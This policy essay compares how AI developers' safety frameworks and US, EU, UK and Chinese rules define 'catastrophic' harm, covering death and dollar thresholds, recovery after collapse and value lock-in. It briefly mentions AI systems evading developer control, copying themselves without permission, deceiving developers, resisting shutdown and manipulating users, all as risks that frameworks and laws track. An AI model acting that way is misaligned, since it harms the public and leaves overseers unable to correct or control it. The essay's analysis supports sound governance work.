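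In a 2020 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez studied the narrower question of whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction within a few decades. She considered catastrophes that killed from half of humanity to 99.99 per cent, with damage to infrastructure and the climate in the worse cases. She thought extinction unlikely in all of them, though she was less sure about the worst. In her view, survivors could live for a time on stored food and other supplies while they learned to farm. Even if she is right, they might never rebuild an industrial society.

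Haydn Belfield surveyed the research in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023). The basic limitation of the evidence is that no global industrial civilization has ever collapsed. After a regional collapse, neighbouring societies kept their crops, tools and writing, and could trade with the survivors or move in. Survival also biases the historical record, as in the collider argument.

Critics of the optimistic view point to differences between modern societies and earlier ones. William MacAskill worries in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people have already burned much of the easily reached coal that powered the first industrial economies, though he still thinks recovery likely. In a 2019 article for the BBC, Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, compared civilization to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb it. Early societies could collapse with little damage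 because most people could still farm or forage, but few people in a modern city could do either.

Recovering from a collapse caused by AI may be harder than in the historical cases because the cause may remain. Survivors of the Black Death could rebuild once it passed. But if a hostile AI system were still running, or if people still had the published model that made the attack possible, the survivors might be attacked again each time they started to recover.

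The chance of recovery determines whether civilizational damage is closer in severity to mass casualties or to extinction. Let r be the probability that humanity never recovers from a collapse that kills 800 million people, and suppose that never recovering is as bad as extinction. If people tolerate a probability t of extinction, they can tolerate a probability of at most t/r for such a collapse.

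The deaths alone also limit what people will tolerate. If tolerance shrinks in proportion to the number of deaths (β = 1), people will accept a probability of 800 million deaths ten times as high as the one they accept for eight billion. This limit equals the one based on the chance of permanent failure when r is 10 per cent. If r is lower, the immediate deaths set the limit, and a collapse counts as a very large mass-casualty event. If r is higher, the chance of permanent failure sets the limit, and a collapse counts as close to extinction. At 50 per cent, people could tolerate only twice the probability of a collapse that they tolerate for extinction.

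This comparison counts only people alive today. For someone who thinks extinction is a hundred times worse than its death toll because it also prevents future generations, the two limits would be equal when r is 0.1 per cent. Nobody can estimate r well enough to rule out a failure rate that low, so that person should treat a collapse almost as cautiously as extinction, even if Ord is right that recovery is likely.

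### Lock-in without deaths

Recovery could also be impossible after an event that kills nobody. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do mental work at least as well as people can, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

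Past regimes fell or changed because their founders died, their successors wanted something else, or their soldiers refused orders. AI systems need not age, so an institution could store a system that understood the founders' aims, keep copies in many places, and use error correction to keep them identical. If the institution doubted a later system's conduct, it could restart the stored one and consult it. If AI systems with the same aims also did the work of police and soldiers, people could not bring the institution down by refusing to obey.

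The result might also involve a permanent loss of human control, but it need not, because the founders could be people who direct their AI systems well while everyone else loses the ability to change course.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that lock-in is technically feasible, not that it is likely. It would require AI systems that reliably kept to the aims they were given, and an institution strong enough to defend itself against every rival. Competing powers might prevent lock-in, or they might agree to it, for example by building a joint institution to enforce a peace treaty. Later generations would then be unable to repeal any mistakes in the treaty.

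The irreversibility effect is extreme here, because lock-in stops people from acting on anything they learn afterwards. Under Ord's definition, a lasting worldwide tyranny of this kind would be an existential catastrophe. It would pass OpenAI's fifth test because nobody could remedy it, but it could fail the third because it need not kill anyone or cause economic loss.

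## What severity levels do AI developers use?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms that advanced AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This definition contains no figures, so it can include a permanent tyranny in which nobody dies, whereas OpenAI's definition may not.

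Google DeepMind (2025) also describes severity in words rather than figures, referring to expected harm "at severe scale" in a September update to its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI has a second definition, with much smaller figures than its first, in a document it wrote to meet its legal duties.

| Developer | Document | Deaths | Money | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
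| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 | $1 billion | Harm from a single incident |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No figure | No figure | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| Google DeepMind | Update to the Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | No figure | No figure | Expected harm "at severe scale" |

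### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that this document and its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's figures are 40 times the Frontier Governance Framework's for deaths and 200 times for economic damage.

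The figures also imply different exchange rates between lives and money. The Preparedness Framework treats 2,000 deaths or grave injuries as equivalent to $200 billion in damage, or $100 million per person. In the governance framework, the rate is $20 million per death. Relative to its threshold for deaths, the Preparedness Framework's threshold for financial damage is therefore five times as high.

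The gap is wide enough to change whether NotPetya counts as a catastrophe. If all its infections are treated as one incident, NotPetya did ten times the governance framework's minimum damage.

That proviso could matter more than the numbers. If a model helped with a hundred attacks that killed 20 people each, the 2,000 deaths could count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, but no single attack would reach the governance framework's 50. OpenAI adds up separate acts in at least one part of the Preparedness Framework. It is studying whether models could survive and copy themselves without permission, and it describes the danger as illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm.

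The governance framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those above 50 deaths or $1 billion, so here too OpenAI could treat a smaller harm as systemic. This framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and only some uses inside the company, while the Preparedness Framework can require safeguards during a model's development. The stricter severity level therefore applies in fewer situations.

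### High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the same severity level for both of its capability thresholds, which differ mainly in whether the route to harm is new. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm by a route "with no ready precedent".

OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ more in their consequences than in their definitions. A model at High needs security controls during development and safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs safeguards against harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Its guideline is to halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

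Because the thresholds depend on novelty, a Critical model does not necessarily cause more expected deaths than a High one. In a hypothetical example, one model helps novices carry out ten extra attacks a year with known agents, each killing 1,000 people. Another model enables an expert to create a new agent, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000. The first model is at High and causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, while the second is at Critical and causes 1,000.

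OpenAI has reasons to be stricter about the second model. No one can tell from past attacks how bad a new agent could be, so the estimate of 100,000 deaths could be far too low. OpenAI associates the biological Critical threshold with millions of deaths, but it has not made that a condition. A new method of attacking well-defended software can be Critical even if no one has shown that it would kill more people than an old one. OpenAI's list of worrying targets for such attacks even includes its own infrastructure.

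OpenAI's two thresholds come from a scale that originally had four levels. In its first Preparedness Framework, the company planned to report each category's risk level both before and after safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and would focus on whether risks reached High or Critical. OpenAI now defines the thresholds by what a model can do and separately assesses whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

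### The rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. According to Constantin, OpenAI had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, and it planned to involve outside organisations in the revision. It is less clear who inside OpenAI is responsible for the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adds that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

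OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by the end of November. On 1 September it judged its Astra model by the existing cyber threshold. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI wanted developers to produce such documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still working on a framework to formalize these practices.

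By November, OpenAI had started using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Each time, reviewers ask whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and for what it can access. This could make the severity level more important, because reviewers can't call protections sufficient without specifying what they must prevent. OpenAI's published severity level is still the one from April 2025.

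### How Anthropic gave up its numbers

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used almost the same figures as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does now. Anthropic adopted its present wording, about existential threats and global destabilisation, in February 2026, when it completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0.

Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any particular law defines it. It addresses specific figures set by law in separate compliance documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep legal definitions separate from their own policies, though OpenAI has figures in both.

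A definition without numbers can include a takeover that kills nobody, and a developer can't avoid meeting it by arguing that the expected death toll is 900 rather than 1,000. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has applied its definition consistently, and its policy uses "catastrophic" for harms of quite different sizes.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons applies only to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". If that meant damage on the scale of COVID-19, as it does in the threshold for novel weapons, few chemical weapons could qualify, although the heading includes them. A nerve agent attack might kill thousands of people, but it would hardly destabilise the world. "Catastrophic" must therefore mean something smaller in the threshold for known weapons than in the general definition.

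The rewrite also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful competitors will set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe.

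For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers stop even well-funded attackers from stealing their models or getting around the models' restrictions. Anthropic itself commits only to covering a wider set of uses with protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then require a strong argument that the risk was contained. If it lost its lead, the obligation to delay would end. Two equally capable and equally dangerous models could therefore lead to different decisions, depending on what other companies were doing. Anthropic says it may pause in other cases but does not commit to it.

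### Which way did the novel-weapons limit move?

Anthropic has rewritten its higher threshold for weapons twice since 2025. In version 2.2, Anthropic called it CBRN-4, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The later versions cover only chemical and biological weapons.

| Version | Who uses the model | What the model must do | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A moderately resourced state programme with experts | Substantially improve the programme's ability to develop weapons | None given with the threshold |
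| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts | Significantly help them to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A well-resourced team | Stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, from design to deployment | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

Anthropic (2026) lists the change among the revisions in version 3.3, which took effect in May, and explains only that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists it as an update.

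The new severity level lowers the threshold, but the new description of the required ability raises it. A model that could help create a disease as bad as COVID-19, but no worse, did not count under version 3.0 but can under version 3.4. A model that gave an expert team substantial help with a much deadlier weapon, without being able to replace a leading specialist, would have reached the threshold in February but not in July.

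On balance the limit has probably moved up. Whether a new disease kills 15 million people or 150 million depends heavily on chance and on how governments respond. Perhaps few models could help a team cause the smaller pandemic but not the larger one, so the change from "far beyond" to "comparable" would affect few models. The step from helping specialists to replacing one is larger. Programmers used AI assistants for years before anyone considered giving them a whole project, and weapons work adds physical tasks that a model cannot practise in text.

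There are two reasons to doubt this. Anthropic's evaluators may already have interpreted "significantly help" strictly, in which case the new wording mostly describes what they were already doing. And nobody has seen a weapon cause a pandemic "far beyond" COVID-19, so a company could always have argued that its model fell short of that. A comparison with a pandemic that people have lived through is easier to apply. So even if the new threshold is higher as written, it could be harder for a company to argue that its model hasn't reached it.

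### Google DeepMind and expected harm

Unlike the others, Google DeepMind gives no figure and uses the phrase "expected harm", which in statistics usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A definition based on that meaning combines the severity level and the risk tolerance in a single quantity, while OpenAI and Anthropic describe only how bad an event would be.

This can include harms that fall below any single-incident figure. If a billion people use a model that sometimes talks users into dangerous decisions, and this gives each user a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a given year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. No single incident would kill 50 people, and most families would never learn that others had lost someone the same way.

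Google DeepMind used the phrase "expected harm" when it added harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. If the phrase has its statistical meaning, it may help explain why the two companies reached different conclusions about a similar ability. Manipulation seldom kills thousands of people at once, but it can slightly harm a great many. However, Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale", so nobody outside the company can tell whether 1,000 expected deaths would qualify.

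In the same update, Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Its earlier approach relied on warning levels for when a model starts to reason deceptively. These levels measure an ability and don't require an estimate of how many people the model might harm.

### Does the severity level determine the capability threshold?

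If OpenAI derives its capability thresholds from severe harm, as it claims, a different severity level should usually produce a different threshold.

OpenAI has unintentionally run this test by publishing two frameworks. Its governance framework has tiers for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. Tier 2 repeats the other framework's High thresholds almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical ones. The governance framework lists the same abilities even though its severity level is far lower.

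On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, with α = 0.7, an event that kills at least 50 people is about 13 times as likely as one that kills at least 2,000. If OpenAI tolerated the same probability for both, the governance framework should allow only about a thirteenth of the hazard that the Preparedness Framework allows. If hazard also doubled with each generation of models, the governance framework's thresholds should be almost four generations lower. The 2026 survey of experts suggested a much flatter curve, on which the smaller event would be only about twice as likely and the gap would be about one generation. If OpenAI instead tolerated a probability 40 times higher for the smaller event, the governance framework's thresholds should be higher than the Preparedness Framework's. The thresholds should coincide only if tolerance fell with severity at the same rate as the probability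 of harm. OpenAI writes in the governance framework that it estimates the probability and severity of harm and accepts only residual risks within "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure for those levels.

OpenAI could reply that the same ability leads to both harms, which is a good defence of the biological threshold. A novice who made a known biological agent might kill 50 people or 5,000, depending on circumstances unrelated to the model, and the model's laboratory help would have been the same either way. Abilities may increase in steps so large that a single step makes anything from a small massacre to a large one possible.

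It works less well for cyberattacks. NotPetya did its damage without any help from AI, partly through a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. OpenAI's lowest cyber tier includes models that may give "material technical assistance" to live operations using known methods. Such a model could plausibly contribute to a billion-dollar attack. If the $1 billion figure had determined the tiers, we would expect another tier between that kind of help and the full automation described in Tier 2. OpenAI uses the tiers to inform its release decisions, but it can still refuse to release a model in the lowest tier if the remaining risk is too high.

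The order of events is clearer for Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, where the company wrote the ability first and added the severity later. In version 2.2, the threshold described help for people with basic technical backgrounds and did not specify the size of the harm. Version 3.0 repeats that description almost word for word, but drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds the new phrase about catastrophic damages.

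Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, although its general definition of catastrophic risk did not change between February and July. The July revision settled a case that people had raised in discussion, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but other obstacles grow at the same time and the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not reach the threshold, because the pace might continue as before. That decision can raise the threshold considerably, and it was based on a view about how research speeds up rather than how much harm is too much.

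Severity has more influence on which dangers a company includes. It may be why OpenAI dropped persuasion. Anthropic's high severity level may also explain why version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic had listed in 2025 as an ability to keep under review. OpenAI has a lower severity level and two thresholds for cyberattacks. This explanation is a guess, since Anthropic has not given severity as its reason.

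Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its five tests for tracking a risk were partly inspired by Meta's Frontier AI Framework, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's. When two frameworks both focus on novices with basic training, the similarity may come more from borrowing than from separate calculations based on an agreed number of deaths.

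On 30 November 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI called for shared limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, which would base thresholds on intelligence rather than on a harm. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each level. For the first level, they would have to show that they could monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. The levels could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggested that the closest available measure of a model's "IQ" was perplexity, or how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests.

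Perplexity is much easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe, and a limit based on it would not require anyone to agree on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. But it would be a poor guide to particular dangers. A shared intelligence limit would treat two models alike if they predicted text equally well, even if only one had learned enough virology to help a weapons team.

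## What severity levels do laws and governments use?

The figures in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

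The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

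New York and Illinois have copied this definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's version as the same, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the version in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical". Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

Summaries of the definition often leave out parts of it. OpenAI writes of 50 "fatalities", and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* of "fifty deaths", although serious injuries count equally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives, but the act requires a harm to be large enough and to come from one of those kinds of conduct.

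### How California arrived at 50 people

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). That document analyses a July 2025 draft of SB 53, which differed from the final act in its casualty threshold and in other ways.

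| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks | The model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for doing so | The model conducts or assists in an attack | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
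| Several events together | A "series of cyberattacks" counts | A "scheme, or course of conduct" counts | Only a single incident counts |

Halving the number of people broadened the definition, but the other changes narrowed it, and for some harms they matter much more. Suppose hackers had used an AI model to help write NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage. The harm would have counted under the July draft because the model assisted in a cyberattack, but it probably would not count under the enacted law because people directed the attack.

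The definition also excludes most accidents. Forecasters surveyed in 2026 thought errors in critical infrastructure were among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster. If a model that runs a power grid makes a mistake and 500 people die in the blackout, it has not helped with a weapon, evaded anyone's control, or done anything resembling the four listed crimes, since an unintentional mistake is neither murder nor assault. SB 1047 also covered conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence, so it might have included this case.

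### What the definitions trigger

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments when they release a model. The severity level determines which risks the framework and summaries have to cover. None of the three laws forbids a developer to release a dangerous model.

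| Law | Harm it refers to | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | Write a safety protocol, undergo yearly audits, be able to shut models down, and not release a model if the risk is unreasonable |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Publish a framework and risk summaries; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | The same, but report within 72 hours |
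| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | The same as in New York, and undergo independent audits |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Evaluate and reduce the risk |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Report it |

The state laws can still delay a release indirectly. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises to withhold models above some capability threshold, the state can punish the company for releasing one. But the company can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer is mostly bound by limits it chose for itself. The maximum penalty for one violation is also only a thousandth of the damage that makes a risk catastrophic. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*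 (2025) that the act makes companies answer for their own commitments, but argued that "mere transparency is insufficient".

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's term "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and removed the ban on deploying such models.

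The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still contains one ban. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and people to contact, so a developer can meet this condition however dangerous its model is.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the governor's signature, starts the audits in 2028. Under that version, auditors check whether a developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, but they do not decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

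Developers must report some incidents far below the 50-person level. In all three states, a loss of control that injures one person is a "critical safety incident". A model's deception of its developer also counts, even if nobody is hurt, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The July draft had no such condition. By September, lawmakers had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that result in harm, one of many changes made to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The condition is poorly suited to stolen weights, because nobody can recall the copies by the time an injury reveals their misuse.

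### Europe's definitions without numbers

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as how likely a harm is, combined with how severe it would be. A "systemic risk" is one specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss.

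*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the law's articles, gives examples of systemic risks. They include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Most of these would fall outside SB 53, either because the model does none of the three things that law lists or because nobody could trace 50 casualties to them. Under the recital, systemic risk also grows with a model's reach, so a model with a thousand times as many users as an equally capable one can pose a greater systemic risk.

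The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, comes closer than the American laws to prohibiting the release of dangerous models. Developers that sign it commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But they also write the criteria for "acceptable", so the Code lets companies set the threshold, much as the state laws do.

The EU sets a much lower severity level for incident reports. One death, serious harm to one person's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is enough to qualify as a "serious incident".

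### Definitions made for other purposes

US federal law defines the two largest severity levels. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The first definition is close to civilizational damage, and the second is narrower than Ord's because it leaves out permanent tyranny. The act requires federal officials to assess and plan for such risks, including those from emerging technologies. It places no duties on AI developers, so it doesn't prevent a company from building a system that would threaten civilization.

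Britain's National Risk Register rates emergencies, from floods to terrorist attacks, on a five-level scale. The highest level, "catastrophic", starts at about 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic losses. An incident that killed 51 people, which would count as a catastrophe under California's law, would be in the middle of the British scale. Officials use the register to decide what to prepare for, so its scale has to distinguish between large emergencies. A law on incident reports needs only one threshold, to determine which incidents must be reported.

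China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, grades risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, rather than by death toll. The EU also includes reach in its definition.

International statements are vaguer. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments including those of the United States and China warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Companies at the Seoul summit the next year promised to define when severe risks would become intolerable, but did not agree on what "severe" meant. A ministerial statement from the same summit gave examples of dangerous abilities, such as meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. Governments apparently found it easier to agree on such abilities than on a threshold number of deaths.

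### How many dollars equal a death?

The exchange rate of $20 million per person in OpenAI's governance framework comes from SB 53. The table compares it with the rates that other definitions imply.

| Definition | People | Money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic's global catastrophe | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
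| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | About 2,000 | About $200 billion | $100 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

US agencies use a similar rate, called the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It reflects how much people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the figure the Department of Transportation used for 2024.

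At that value, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million, so SB 53's two thresholds are reasonably well matched, with the financial one about one and a half times as high as the one for deaths. OpenAI's thresholds are much further apart. Its 2,000 deaths would be equivalent to about $27 billion, and its financial threshold is roughly seven times that. A financial disaster therefore has to be much worse than a deadly one before OpenAI treats it as severe, which may be deliberate in a framework about the worst harms.

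SB 53's injury threshold matches its financial threshold much less closely than its death threshold does. The Department of Transportation values a serious injury at about a tenth of the value of a life, or $1.4 million. At that value, 51 serious injuries are equivalent to $73 million, about a fourteenth of the act's financial threshold. SB 53 does not define "serious injury". A chemical attack that hospitalized 51 people and killed nobody could therefore be a catastrophe under the act, while an attack by an unsupervised model that cost companies $900 million would not.

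When either of two harms is enough to count as a catastrophe, the more likely one largely determines the limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model adds a 2 per cent yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs more than $1 billion, and a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of one that kills or injures more than 100 people. The chance of at least one of these is between 2 and 2.1 per cent. If lawmakers lower the casualty threshold to 50 people, the chance of exceeding it rises to about 0.16 per cent, assuming α is 0.7 as before, but the chance of at least one of the two harms hardly changes.

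For biological weapons, where deaths matter more than property damage, the same change would cut the permitted hazard by nearly 40 per cent. The choice between 50 and 100 deaths therefore mainly affects the limit for biological weapons. Setting a different limit for cyberattacks requires changing the monetary threshold for damage.

SB 53's financial test covers intangible as well as tangible property but excludes falls in the value of shares, so a hacked company whose market value dropped by $20 billion could still be below the threshold. It is less clear whether lost sales count as a "loss of property", and they could make up much of the cost of an attack like NotPetya.

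Inflation will also lower the threshold, because SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not adjust its dollar figure. If prices rise 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys now.

A forecast made for one definition of catastrophe does not transfer easily to another. SB 53's financial threshold is a hundred times lower than the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which would make the event the act defines more likely. But the act also sets conditions about conduct, which would make that event less likely.

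### What makes a risk "foreseeable and material"?

SB 53 defines the size of the harm precisely but not its probability. The risk must be "material", which presumably excludes trivial risks, but the act does not specify whether that means a yearly chance of at least one in 100 or only one in 100,000.

By coincidence, HSE's criterion for major accidents also concerns 50 deaths. If Californian courts adopted HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year, a developer could create only a fiftieth of the risk that a one-in-100 rule would permit. Doubling or halving the law's casualty threshold would change the permitted risk by less.

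SB 1047 used a different test, "unreasonable risk". In American negligence cases, judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would cost less than the size of the harm multiplied by how much the precaution reduces its probability. A safeguard that removes a one-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in damage is worth up to $1 million. Under this rule, a harm ten times as large justifies ten times the spending, which corresponds to β = 1 in the earlier example. The rule also lets a developer argue that a risk is reasonable because avoiding it would cost too much. Under SB 53, that cost should not affect whether a risk is catastrophic, but the label has smaller consequences because it leads only to disclosure.

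The word "foreseeable" may make the law harder to apply to the largest harms. Developers can foresee that someone will misuse a model to make a known weapon, because people have made such weapons before, but they could argue that nobody could have foreseen an entirely new route to extinction. The legislature limited this defence by naming AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the act's findings, so a company can hardly claim that it never considered them.

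Harm can also count under these laws when it results from misuse. Article 3 of the EU AI Act explicitly includes misuse that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", and SB 53 covers weapons that other people build with a model's help.

### How much must the model contribute?

Most catastrophes would have several causes. A group that releases a pathogen needs money, equipment and skill as well as a model's advice, so a law has to specify how much the model must contribute before the law applies.

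An early version of SB 1047 covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The later version required that the model cause or "materially enable" the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that New York's original bill was narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

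Suppose that a group has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a deadly attack alone and a 12 per cent chance with a model's help. The developer could argue that the attack was not significantly harder without the model, since the group would probably have done as well with textbooks. It could also argue that the attack was not a probable consequence, because it had only a 12 per cent chance of success even with the model. Under SB 53, a prosecutor could answer that the group consulted the model at every stage and that one-sixth of its chance of success came from the model, which could well be a material contribution. The developer would be below the limit under two of the tests and perhaps above it under the third, although the model and the number of deaths were the same.

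SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form. It counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. SB 1047's weaker exclusion counted any source other than a covered model, which could have included smaller AI models. Without SB 53's wording, each company could point to the others' models, and the baseline would rise with every release. OpenAI avoids the same problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

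### One incident or many?

SB 53 does not define "single incident", and similar wording has led to expensive disputes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two. The insurance covered up to about $3.5 billion per occurrence. Juries decided differently for different insurers, depending on the wording that applied to each.

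An AI system could cause the same difficulty in software. If an unsupervised model used one flaw to attack 500 companies over a month and each lost $3 million, the losses would total $1.5 billion. The July draft covered this as a single course of conduct. Under the final wording, a developer could argue that there were 500 incidents, each far too small to qualify.

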